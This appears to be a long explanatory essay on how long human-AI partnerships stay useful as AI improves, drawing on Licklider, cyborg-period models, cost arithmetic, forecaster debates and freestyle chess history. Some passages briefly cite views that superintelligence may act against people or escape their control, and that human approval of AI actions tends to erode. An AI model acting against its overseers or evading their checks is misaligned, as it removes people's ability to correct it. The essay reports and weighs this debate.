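# How long human-AI cyborgs will stay useful as AI and robots improve

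## What is a human-AI cyborg, and what would make one useful?

A human-AI cyborg is a person who works so closely with AI that it makes more sense to judge the two as one producer than separately. A radiologist who reads scans alongside a diagnostic program can be one without any implant, and so can a programmer who spends the day directing software that writes code. Some people who study the future of AI expect such partnerships to run most of research and industry for decades. Others expect autonomous AI, meaning AI that completes whole tasks without human help, to make the human unnecessary much sooner. Who is right depends mostly on what machines will be able to do, but also on what "useful" means, a word both sides use loosely.

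Clynes and Kline (1960) coined the term "cyborg" in a space medicine paper, *Cyborgs and Space*, for an astronaut with built-in devices that adapt the body to conditions outside a spacecraft. One of their examples was a small implanted capsule, already tried in rats and rabbits, that slowly releases a drug. Connected to a blood pressure sensor, the capsule could hold the astronaut's blood pressure at a chosen level without conscious effort. The device would handle this routine regulation and leave the person "free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel". Much of the later writing about people and computers also assigns routine work to the machine and thinking to the person, but AI that can do some of the thinking puts that division in doubt.

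### The forms a cyborg can take

The most common form by far is a person using ordinary software. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) studied 244 consultants using GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, on a business problem. It sorted them by whether the person or the AI chose what to do and how to do it. About 60% decided what they wanted and let the AI shape much of the method, in constant back-and-forth. The paper calls only this group "cyborgs". Another 14% made both decisions themselves and used the AI for selected tasks. The paper calls them "centaurs", a term from chess for a human-computer team in which the person decides. Both groups are human-AI cyborgs in the broader sense of the word.

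The remaining 27%, the "self-automators", barely fit the definition. They handed over both decisions, typically by pasting all the data into one or two prompts. According to *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 44% of them accepted the output without changing a word. They were nominally working with AI, but the output must have been close to what the AI would have produced alone.

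A second form adds equipment that the person wears or operates from a distance. For example, a technician might wear glasses that show AI-generated instructions, or an operator might steer a robot in another city while software handles its balance and grip. This form includes physical work, where a person's hands may be as useful as their judgement. A third form uses a brain-computer interface, a device that connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. The fourth is a person who has enhanced abilities from drugs, genetic selection or similar means and uses AI like anybody else.

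*The coming technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), listed the last two forms, very close computer-human interfaces and biological improvement of the intellect, as separate routes to superhuman intelligence. An implant improves the channel between the person and the machine, so it helps when that channel is the slow part of the work and the person has something useful to contribute. Biological enhancement improves what the person can contribute.

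### Licklider's partnership and its expected end

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), the classic case for the partnership, appeared in the same year as the word "cyborg". J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who turned to computing, proposed that people and computers should work together about as closely as a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. His evidence was a study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he counted as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs, teaching an assistant to plot them. Once he had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio the same way, so he spent several hours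 making the figures comparable, and then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He also noticed that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was manageable.

One man's diary is weak evidence, and Licklider admitted that his sample was inadequate, but the figure helps explain the logic of the partnership. If a computer had done the whole 85 per cent instantly, Licklider would still have had to do the other 15 per cent, so he could have done at most between six and seven times as much work. His own thinking would have been the bottleneck, a step that limits total output however much the other steps improve. Under those conditions a better computer makes the person more valuable, but this reasoning fails once a computer can do the 15 per cent too.

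Licklider divided the work accordingly. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very unlikely situations and fill in where the computer had no applicable routine. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations, draw graphs and make elementary evaluations of possible courses of action. It would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but in a clearly secondary role. Computers already do some of the work he assigned to people. For example, Licklider expected people to remember that somebody had done relevant work around 1947 and roughly which journal it was in, but people have long used search engines for this.

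Licklider contrasted symbiosis with two other arrangements. In "mechanically extended man", a phrase he took from the engineer J. D. North, the person supplies the initiative and direction, and the machine only extends the person's arm or eye. In the "humanly extended machine", engineers tried to automate a system completely, fell short, and left people to do the rest. These people, he wrote, "are there more to help than to be helped". They can be extremely useful, since the system may stop without them, but their position is weak because their job is whatever engineers have not yet automated, and each improvement in the machine takes away some of it. A person can gradually move from symbiosis into this role without a change of job title.

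Licklider expected symbiosis to last for a fairly long interim, but not forever. He was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration" to machines alone, and he wrote that only humans would set the goals, "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980, which left perhaps five years to build the partnership and 15 to use it. He added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", and he thought those years should be intellectually the most creative in human history.

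Licklider's range of 10 to 500 years is so wide that it barely counts as a forecast, but it has held up better than his specific estimates. In December 2023, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (*Licklider 1960*) judged that Licklider was right about computers extending human thought for a long time but badly wrong about the dates. Licklider expected speech recognition to take perhaps five years, and Karpathy put the true figure at about 62. Karpathy also doubted that machines were making militarily significant decisions alone even in 2023, let alone by 1980.

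I think the interim's length so far is poor evidence of how much longer it will last. In Karpathy's explanation for the delay, the AI programs that impressed Licklider were false starts, built on hand-written rules of logic, and the methods that eventually worked needed vastly more computing power and digitised text than existed in 1960. The interim lasted because of that obstacle, which is now gone.

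### Human, cyborg and AI periods

Licklider wrote about a single interim period for thinking in general. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *Cyborg Periods*, argue that there will be many, one for each field of work. A field begins in a human period, when people clearly outperform AI and get little or no help from it. It enters a cyborg period when people and AI have different strengths and a team of both beats either alone. In the AI period, AI has overtaken people, and what they add ranges from negligible to harmful. Based on the AI of early 2023, the post placed high-level organisational decisions in the human period; programming, trading and visual art in the cyborg period; and chess, the standard example, in the AI period. These placements, particularly that of programming, need to be reassessed for current AI.

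Not every field may follow this sequence. Kulveit and Hadshar say that some fields may never reach an AI period, some may have only a very brief cyborg period, and some may go straight from people to AI. They also expect the fields to affect one another. For instance, if AI became very good at persuasion first, it could change research by making some lines of inquiry unpopular.

The same few AI models serve every field, but fields change at different times, partly because they demand different standards. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models a task as an amount of uncertainty that must be removed before the result is usable. Without AI, a person's working time is proportional to the whole distance from random guessing to the required accuracy. With AI, it is proportional only to the distance from the AI's accuracy to the required accuracy. For example, if a program labels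 95 images in 100 correctly, a shop that sorts product photographs and needs only 90 has no human work left, while a hospital that needs 99 still has plenty. The paper's model is a good start at explaining why strict fields change later than lenient ones, but it treats human and AI work as perfect substitutes, so it cannot represent a team that achieves something neither could achieve separately.

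The periods are hard to tell apart because nearly everybody now uses some AI and nearly every AI system involves people. A comment under Kulveit and Hadshar's post suggests distinguishing them by the best way to spend a $1,000 project budget. In the human period, the best plan spends all of it on people. In the cyborg period, the best plan splits it between people and AI, and would still include both if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, the best plan spends all of it on AI, and moving even one dollar to people makes the result worse.

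Another commenter objected that a team of a person and an AI can never be worse than the AI, since the person can always accept the AI's suggestion. That is true of a person who knows when to accept. Someone whose advice is worse than the AI's in 999 cases out of 1,000 could still help in the remaining one, but only if there is a reliable way to tell which case it is. A person who accepts every suggestion adds nothing and still costs money. The reply in the thread was that in chess, buying more hardware could probably match whatever the person adds, which for most practical purposes puts chess in the AI period.

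The money test has a weakness, as the comment points out. Even where AI does all the work better, people may still have to tell it what they want and whether they like the result. The comment leaves open which period such a field would belong to. For judging usefulness, it seems better to distinguish contributing to the work from being the customer, just as we distinguish building a house from ordering one.

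### Three questions, three answers

Arguments about human-AI teams often mix three questions: whether the AI helps the person, whether the person helps the AI, and whether that help is worth the resources it takes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, define terms that separate the first two. Human augmentation compares the team's performance with the person's alone, while human-AI synergy compares it with that of whichever partner does better alone. When the AI is the stronger partner, synergy means that the person's contribution makes the team better than the AI alone. When the person is stronger, the team must beat the person to show synergy. If the team scores 80, the person 90 and the AI 60, there is no synergy, because the person does better alone even though the team beats the AI.

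The time and money that collaboration takes get much less attention. *PLACO* (2026), a method for choosing which people to consult on a task, points out that earlier methods assume human input is always available and so treat it as nearly free. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) make the same complaint about research on complementarity, their word for synergy. The usual measure is yes or no, so a tiny gain that takes hours of expert time counts the same as a large gain that takes seconds. They propose measuring the net gain, Δ − λc, instead. Here Δ is the error of the better partner alone minus the error of the team, c is the time or money spent on working together, and λ is the rate that converts c into units of error. The partnership is efficient when the net gain is above zero. Each institution has to choose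 λ for itself, and Ferrario and colleagues want it to publish and defend the choice.

The answers can differ widely. Suppose a person alone produces 70 units of some valuable output, AI alone produces 100, and the two together produce 103. Including the person uses up the equivalent of 5 units in wages, waiting and coordination.

| Question | Comparison | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI help the person? | 103 against 70 | Yes, by 33 units |
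| Does the person help the AI? | 103 against 100 | Yes, by 3 units |
| Is the person worth including? | 3 gained, 5 spent | No, a loss of 2 units |

The team performs better than every other option, but an employer who cares only about output would still leave the person out, because the person's marginal contribution is minus 2. Marginal contribution is what the team produces beyond what the AI would produce alone, less the cost of including the person. Enthusiasts who cite the first row and sceptics who cite the third are both reading the table correctly.

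Small changes would reverse this result. If including the person cost 2 units instead of 5, the marginal contribution would be plus 1. It would also be positive if each unit of output were worth twice as much and the person's wages stayed the same. This is why a hospital or an aircraft maker may reasonably keep people for an improvement that an advertising agency would ignore. The $1,000 test is stricter because it compares the person with other things the money could buy. If spending the same 2 units on extra computing would raise output by 4, the person would still be worth including, but the computing would be a better use of the money.

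Whether better AI makes a person more or less worth including depends on what the person contributes. Suppose the output of the AI alone doubles from 100 to 200, and the person still costs 5. If the person adds a fixed 3 units, say by catching the same few mistakes as before, including them still loses 2. If the person adds 3 per cent, say by choosing a slightly better direction for the whole effort, the team makes 206, and the person is now worth including because the extra 6 exceeds their cost. If the AI improved by learning to do exactly what the person used to do, the person adds nothing. Much of the disagreement about how long cyborgs will last is about which of these cases is typical.

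*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of the information a source of advice provides on its own from its value to somebody who already has another source, which can be larger or smaller. The paper applies this to AI as an adviser. A more accurate AI may do little for an expert if it has improved only at things the expert already knew. By the same reasoning, a brilliant diagnostician, however valuable alone, adds almost nothing to an AI that already has the same knowledge. A person stays useful by knowing something the AI doesn't or by making different mistakes. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) similarly ties synergy to how well the person and the AI correct each other's mistakes. In seven clinical data sets, it found that synergy was far from guaranteed, with a "dominance trap" in settings where the AI was already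 performing well.

Adding a radiologist to an AI can make diagnosis more accurate for one condition and less accurate for another, even with the same radiologists and the same chest X-rays. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used assessments by 159 professional radiologists, some made with an AI's opinion and some without. It scored each stated probability from 0 to 1, with higher scores for those closer to the correct diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a cloudiness in the lungs, the AI alone scored 0.697 and radiologists who saw its opinion scored 0.771. For abnormalities in the middle of the chest, around the heart, the AI alone scored 0.768 and the assisted radiologists scored 0.743.

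Gao and colleagues then trained a program to decide, film by film, whether to consult a radiologist. With no penalty for consulting, the program called for a radiologist on 94% of the test films for lung opacity and 78% for the heart region, but for the heart region the score was the same as the AI's alone. A penalty of 0.02 points per consultation cut the rates to 54% and 1.5%. The lung opacity score was then 0.774, slightly better than when assisted radiologists read every film. At a penalty of 0.10 points, the program never called for a radiologist, although radiologists could still have improved the lung readings. These results rest on 65 test films and on AI readings from 2023 or earlier. They also exclude the trials in which radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, where they would be most likely to have information the AI lacked.

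## What do the two sides claim, and where do they disagree?

Both sides agree that people who work closely with AI are useful today, and most writers on both sides expect that AI will eventually no longer need them. They disagree about how fast what a person adds will shrink as AI improves, and about whether new work will keep restoring it. Each case rests on four premises, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

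### The case for lasting usefulness

1. AI improves unevenly. It gets very good at some tasks while still failing at others, so people keep filling the gaps.
2. Physical work lags behind digital work. Even if software could do everything that people do on a computer, people would still have to build, repair and carry things.
3. Organisations adapt slowly. Before a capable AI changes how a firm works, somebody has to turn it into a suitable product, and the firm has to reorganise around it.
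4. People keep supplying goals and judgement. When AI takes over one kind of work, people think of new things they want, and move on to specifying and supervising.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, defended all four in an early 2026 essay about the "cyborg era", when people and AI both contribute meaningfully to a wide range of work. He thinks a single AI agent will eventually be able to do everything a person does, probably in five to ten years, which is later than the most bullish forecasters expect. Even then, he argues, a shortage of capable robots would limit what AI could do in the physical world, and somebody would have to build products that fit local needs and laws. Firms would also have to organise the new intelligence well enough to profit from it. He compares the process to immigration and international trade, which also give an economy access to many new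 minds, and which economies absorb gradually and unevenly.

Krier lists four conditions for the end of the cyborg era. AI must be so superior that a person gets in the way, computing power must be very abundant, the bottlenecks must have disappeared, and nobody must want anything specifically human any more. Together these conditions make the end look remote, but only the first concerns how useful a cyborg is. If a person makes the result worse, an employer has no reason to include them, however scarce computing power is elsewhere. The other three are mostly about whether people can still find paid work. People might want human singers for centuries after AI could sing better, but those singers would not need to be cyborgs. Similarly, *What Will Remain for People to Do?* argues that comparative advantage would leave some paid work for people even if machines were better at every task, but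 people might do that work without AI.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case mainly on slow adoption. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish new AI methods, the products companies build from them, and the adoption of those products, and argue that each advances at its own speed. A better language model changes little in a law firm until someone builds a reliable legal product and the firm changes how it divides up its work. They therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, as earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity did. They describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025, but people and organisations remain in control, and controlling AI takes up a growing share of people's jobs.

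Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual comparison between AI and an unaided person. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have its help, since people can use other intelligences as tools. This holds only if people know when to defer to the AI, and the same condition applies to the claim that a team can never do worse than its AI.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position for readers who had seen much stronger AI. They sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable AI and its effects. Many heads of AI companies, in their view, take only the transformative power seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Others take only the obstacles seriously and want technology to fit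 existing professions and organisations. Kapoor and his co-authors take both seriously. For example, they accept that AI may speed up drug discovery and that clinical trials would still take years, and then ask how to make the trials faster. If such reforms succeed, organisations will adapt faster, which will weaken one of the reasons to expect a long cyborg period.

Part of the case that cyborgs will stay useful is a recommendation about what kind of AI to build. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), researchers at Meta's AI laboratory FAIR, urge developers to build AI that is specifically good at doing research with people, from the first ideas to the experiments. They think this is safer and easier to achieve than building AI that improves itself. They may be right about safety, but if autonomous AI turned out to do research faster,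 the partnership would survive only where people deliberately chose to keep it.

### The case for early obsolescence

1. The machine half of the partnership improves quickly, while the human half stays much the same.
2. Developers can copy AI and speed it up. Once one AI can do a job, its owner can run thousands of copies, while each new human expert takes decades to raise and train.
3. The person therefore becomes the slow part, and waiting for them eventually costs more than their help is worth.
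4. Human enhancement cannot restore the balance, because it starts from further behind and moves more slowly than AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued much of this case in a reply to Krier. He thought the essay was a good account of what would happen if AI did not start improving itself rapidly. He mainly objected to Krier's claim that a person keeps a place as long as the person and the AI together do even slightly better than the AI alone. Mowshowitz answered that this is true only while the people are, in effect, already on the payroll. Involving slow people is expensive, and a firm might need very few of them. In the earlier example, the person meets Krier's condition by adding 3 units of output, but Mowshowitz would also subtract the 5 that the person costs.

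As AI gets faster, waiting for a person can take up a larger share of the total time, even if the person works as well as before. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to write a piece of software and a programmer takes one hour to check it. Skipping the check would save a tenth of the total time. If a later AI does the same work in six minutes, the check takes up more than 90 per cent of the total, and a firm that skips it finishes 11 times as fast. The firm may still want the check, particularly if a mistake would be disastrous, but it has a much stronger reason to look for another way of catching mistakes.

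Both sides in effect agree that the person will be the bottleneck. The person is still valuable if the work can't be done without them, as with Licklider's 15 per cent, but otherwise only slows the work down. So AI's speed is a reason to expect early obsolescence only in work where AI can do the human part tolerably well, or where a slightly worse result is acceptable.

The best-known argument about enhancement comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare enhanced people to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to compete with the Ford Model T. They accept that a cyborg horse could in principle keep up with the fastest racing car, but argue that people would build the racing car long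 before the horse, even if work on the horse had begun up to 20 years before the first mass-market car.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to brain-computer interfaces. Screens already put words into the brain quite efficiently, and keyboards and mice are hard to beat for getting instructions out. To do much better, an implant would have to connect correctly to a person's thoughts, beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from knowing how the brain represents these. If scientists began to work this out, AI researchers might be able to use the partial discovery before biologists could. AI could also copy any advantage the implant gave. They write that if an enhanced person could control ten computers at once, an AI could control a million, and do it ten thousand times faster.

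The comparison works well against enhancing people to keep up with AI. It works less well against ordinary cyborgs, who use AI and don't need to outperform it. Their closest equivalent in 1908 is the driver. Cars replaced horses within a few decades, but they needed human drivers for the rest of the century because engineers had automated pulling but not steering. Drivers stayed useful without getting any faster, and became dispensable only where engineers automated driving too. A superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, so it would leave few jobs like steering. For Yudkowsky and Soares, then, the length of the cyborg period depends mostly on how soon superintelligence arrives.

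They still support human enhancement because they think smarter people might help humanity find a way out of the danger. They consider enhancement too slow if AI progress continues without restraint, but they want governments to halt AI development, which would give enhancement more time.

Others who hold the early view argue mainly from the speed of recent progress. Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a debate in which Lifland conceded that Kapoor's slow transition was plausible, but thought it much more likely that rapid progress would continue and that an AI remote worker far faster than any human would soon be available. In a widely shared essay of early 2026, Matt Shumer warned that AI would threaten every kind of computer work in the medium term. *In the Loop.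 On the Loop. Out of the Loop* (2026) contrasts his essay with "The cyborg workplace", an article in *The Economist*.

### How long is "a long time"?

Krier wrote that he expected cyborgs to last a long time. Mowshowitz reports that he asked Krier what this meant, and that Krier answered about 10 to 20 years, starting now. Mowshowitz thinks the cyborg era might well last that long if AI does not rapidly improve itself and people stay alive and in control. But he headed that part of his reply with a warning that the era would end within our lifetimes. The two are therefore largely describing the same 10 to 20 years, Krier with optimism and Mowshowitz as a warning.

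The forecasts that people quote against each other often measure different things.

| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Time span |
|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI | Human-level AI performance on most or all professional tasks | 12 to 18 months from February 2026 |
| Krier | A single AI agent that can do everything a person does | 5 to 10 years |
| Krier | People and AI both contributing to a wide range of work | 10 to 20 years |
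| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformative effects on the economy and society | Decades |

Suleyman's forecast, quoted in *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?*, is by far the shortest, but it could come true without contradicting the others. AI could match professionals on most of their tasks by August 2027, and people could still be needed for the remaining tasks, for physical work, and in firms that had not yet reorganised. The forecasts of "decades" and "10 to 20 years" also overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor do not forecast what happens after the stage they describe. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. Their essay therefore only weakly supports the view that cyborgs will be useful indefinitely.

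Krier and Mowshowitz still disagree about what the 10 to 20 years would be like. Krier expects people to keep finding new things to do. Mowshowitz expects unemployment to rise steadily in the second half of the period, with the human-AI partnership surviving for fewer and fewer people. On his view, the average cyborg could stop being useful well before the era ends.

How long cyborgs stay useful also affects what people should learn. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) argued that if AI amplifies what people can do, this is the best time to build skills that complement it, including judgement and taste. *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* argues that skill at working with AI will matter only for a time, because smarter AI is easier to work with and will make the skill irrelevant once it surpasses human workers. Both can be good advice,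 depending on the learner's age. A skill that stays useful for 15 years is well worth learning at 50, but might be a poor basis for the education of an eight-year-old, who would turn 18 just as the shorter version of Krier's era ended.

### Where the premises conflict

Both sides agree that AI's abilities are uneven now. The early side expects developers to close the gaps. Ide and Talamàs (2026), in *The Turing Valley*, describe developers as increasingly seeking AI that performs consistently well across domains, and note that leading economists fear such AI would be a closer substitute for human labour. Companies also have a commercial reason to close the gaps, since automating the last human step in a job can make them a lot of money.

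Kapoor and colleagues, on the other hand, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. The best evidence would come from giving successive AI models the same long, open-ended projects and having experts judge the results. If each new model still failed at the same parts of the work, people could expect to keep doing those parts for a long time. If the failures became rarer and kept shifting to different parts, people would have trouble knowing where they were needed. High scores on tests with checkable answers are much weaker evidence, because neither side denies that AI does well on them.

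In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan said it would also count against his view if AI generalised significantly from games to more open-ended tasks, or if simulations of the world became truly convincing. Either development would let AI learn a great deal without slow trial and error in real workplaces.

The biggest disagreement, which is closely related, is whether slow organisations can slow AI itself. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts two pictures of progress. In *AI 2027*, a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation. In Narayanan and Kapoor's picture, progress depends on a loop between research and real use, so researchers have to wait for companies to build products and for customers to adopt them. If the isolated laboratory is realistic, hospitals that take 20 years to reorganise would do little to slow AI research. Evidence about how much AI research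 AI can do without people is directly relevant, because an AI company can adopt its own inventions immediately. Narayanan partly accepts this point. He defends his framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement (AI that automates AI research). He also argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Slow adoption can also keep people in jobs after they stop being useful, which weakens it as a reason to expect cyborgs to stay useful. Suppose a hospital takes 15 years to let an AI read scans alone, even though the AI reads them better without a radiologist by the end of the first year. The radiologist keeps the job for all 15 years but makes the readings worse for the last 14. Slow adoption shows that people add something only when the delay comes from work that AI cannot do yet, such as adapting a product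 to unusual local conditions. To find out whether it does, researchers need to compare the team with the AI alone inside real organisations, and few employers have a reason to run that experiment.

Competition may also shorten the delay. A Carnegie Endowment paper on the AI jobs debate reports that the more alarmed participants expect pressure from "AI-first" businesses to accelerate layoffs elsewhere. A new firm that starts with AI doing most of the work has no old habits to change. If such firms quickly take customers from established ones, the decades-long delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expect will look too long, but it will look more reasonable if the new firms face the same legal and practical obstacles as everyone else. Gradual change in the first few years would fit either outcome. *AI is Not Normal Technology* raises this objection to *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that AI's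 effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies.

The two sides disagree much less about physical work. Shumer's warning covers work done on a computer, and Krier complains that people generalise from such work to everything else. The sides differ over how long robots will take to catch up, so the relevant evidence is how reliably robots work in unfamiliar places, what they cost, and how quickly factories can make them. The kind of help people would give in the meantime also matters. A person who moves boxes on an AI's instructions is useful, but does very different work from the researcher or manager whom most defenders of the cyborg have in mind.

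The disagreement about goals and judgement is the hardest to settle. Krier argues that the world never runs out of problems, since people today have more wants than ever even though machines have taken over almost everything people did in ancient times. He adds that tastes change, so an AI that had learned everything about today's tastes would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz replies that new tasks help people only if they can do them better than AI, or at least well enough to be worth employing. Otherwise, AI will do each new job from the start. He allows that a few people might stay useful as judges of taste, but points out that such work has never employed many.

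Krier accepts that people may eventually stop moving up to a higher level of supervision when AI takes over the level below. He imagines people asking for a new underwater theme park, which AIs would prefer to build without human involvement. These people would still supply a goal, but as customers. Mowshowitz objects that even this assumes AI will keep working for people's benefit, which he thinks is unlikely by default.

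Narayanan and Kapoor also see a limit to supervision. If a person must approve every action an AI takes, they write, most of the benefit of automation disappears, and either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. They expect people to find better forms of control. This is a substantial concession to the early side, because a person in the loop must then contribute enough to justify the time they take. Experiments could test whether better forms of control exist by comparing an AI that people direct only at important moments with the same AI directing itself on the same budget. Researchers would learn most by repeating the comparison with each new generation of AI. If the human contribution held steady or grew, that would be good evidence for a long cyborg period, even if the contribution were small.

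Narayanan and Kapoor also offer a more direct test of judgement. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Election forecasts are easy to score afterwards. If AI working alone clearly and repeatedly beat people who had such tools, the claim that human judgement remains special would fail one of its few precise tests.

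Finally, the early side assumes that the human half of the partnership hardly improves. Krier, Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, since their arguments depend on gaps in AI and on slow institutions, not on implants or genetics. Weston and Foerster come closest to denying it, because they expect collaboration to make people more capable as well as the AI. To test this, researchers would have to check whether people get better at the part of the work that AI still needs from them at least as fast as AI learns to do that part itself. It would not be enough to show that people produce more with AI than without it.

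## What happened to human-computer teams in chess?

Chess is the usual example of a cyborg period that has already ended, and its history is recorded well enough to check the claim. In 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. He then proposed "advanced chess", in which both players may consult a computer during the game, and some of the world's best players played it in León, Spain, between 1998 and 2002.

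Freestyle chess dropped the remaining restrictions. Anyone could enter and use several computers, a database, or a grandmaster friend, or let an engine (a chess-playing program) play alone. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored the eight largest freestyle tournaments, which ran online from 2005 to 2008. Engines were by then stronger than any person, but teams in which a person made the final decisions consistently took first place, as Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) point out in *Modeling the Centaur*.

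### The amateurs who beat the grandmasters

ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) announced on 19 June 2005 that two amateurs had won the first of these tournaments. Four days earlier, with four entrants left, the chess news site had tentatively concluded that the most powerful player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. Two entries running Hydra, a program with special hardware and up to 32 processors, did not reach the quarter-finals.

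The winners, Zackary Stephen and Steven Cramton, were a database administrator and a school soccer coach from New Hampshire. They gave their US chess ratings as 1381 and 1685 in *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (Stephen and Cramton, 2005). Those ratings are ordinary for club players and far below any grandmaster's. They used three home computers, one of which belonged to Cramton's father.

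In his New York Review of Books essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov famously concluded from their win that a weak player with a machine and a good process is better than a strong machine alone. More surprisingly, he argued, the same team is also better than a strong player with a machine and a worse process. *The Rise and Fall*, a history of human-computer chess, calls this "Kasparov's Law".

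One tournament win is weak evidence for a general rule. Stephen and Cramton admitted that they probably had a losing position in one of their games, and two years later an entry under the same team name came 54th of 112 in the sixth tournament, according to the results in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007). But no grandmaster qualified for that final either. Shoresh and Loewenstein also cite a study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, who compared the same people's results in ordinary and freestyle tournaments and found no correspondence between them. This finding supports Kasparov's claim that a person's own strength at chess mattered little, but it doesn't show that process mattered instead.

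### What the person did

People chose the openings. For the third game of the final, against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, Stephen and Cramton picked a line that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games, and they ordered their early moves to tempt Dobrov into it. On move 16 they played a pawn advance that Stephen had found in an old correspondence game, in a position that the opening books considered fine for Black.

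People also weighed different engines' evaluations against each other. Stephen and Cramton usually narrowed the choice to three moves or fewer, analysed different lines separately, and then compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They had learned how each engine tended to evaluate particular types of position. On move 23 of their win against Dobrov, they rejected the move that nearly every engine ranked first because another move interfered with Black's only sensible plan.

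The third job was to direct the engine's search. An engine can't examine every continuation equally deeply, so it spends less effort on moves that look bad early on. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, took advantage of this in a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. Correspondence players have days to think about each move, and their international federation, the ICCF, allows them to use engines. Edwards (2023) explains in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* that his 12th move appeared to lose a knight, and engines kept rating it a mistake for days. But if Black took the knight, White could sacrifice a bishop and win by force. When Edwards set up the position after the sacrifice and restarted the engine from there, it rated White as winning.

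Edwards had written a book about this type of sacrifice, so he knew where to look. He supplied one idea, and the engine did most of the calculation needed to check it. A person can be useful this way while doing only a tiny share of the work.

### Were the teams really better?

Tournament results depend on a few games, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the quality of the moves. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013), he used the engine Stockfish 4 to judge 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. Each performance covered at least 100 moves. Half of the engine performances came from international computer championships, and the rest from CEGT, which runs long matches between engines.

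Regan ranked the performances in three ways: by how often the player chose Stockfish's preferred move, by the average size of the player's errors, and by the same average with errors scaled to how lopsided the position was. If the teams and the engines were equally good, each should have taken about half of the top places. When ranked by how often they matched Stockfish's move, the teams took 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On the two error measures, they took slightly less than half of the top places.

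The result was weaker because the CEGT engines made smaller errors than the engines in other events. The CEGT engines also had more time. They had two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle players started with 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus a few seconds per move. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the teams.

The matching measure probably overstates how well the teams played, though. A team that consults several engines tends to play moves the engines agree on, and Stockfish is likely to agree with those moves too. The teams still led on this measure when Regan added games by the stronger engines of the next five years, which suggests that it measures something besides strength. Errors are closer to what decides games, and by that measure the teams were roughly level with the engines. Together with the tournament wins, Regan's figures suggest that people gave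 the best teams an edge, but probably a small one.

### How the human contribution shrank

The organisers were already trying to protect the human role in 2006. The second Freestyle tournament gave each player only 45 minutes plus 5 seconds per move, and four engines playing alone reached the final. Nickel (2006) reported in *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* that the engine Rybka, playing alone, finished third, one place behind its programmer, Vasik Rajlich, who played with its help. The organisers planned to return to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds per move so that people could play "a more constructive role".

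By the sixth tournament, in June 2007, about half of the entrants let their engines play automatically, and Nickel counted five such entries among the ten finalists. One of them, running on 32 processors, won the qualifying stage but came only sixth in the final. Rajlich won the final with his wife Iweta, another strong player, according to *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007).

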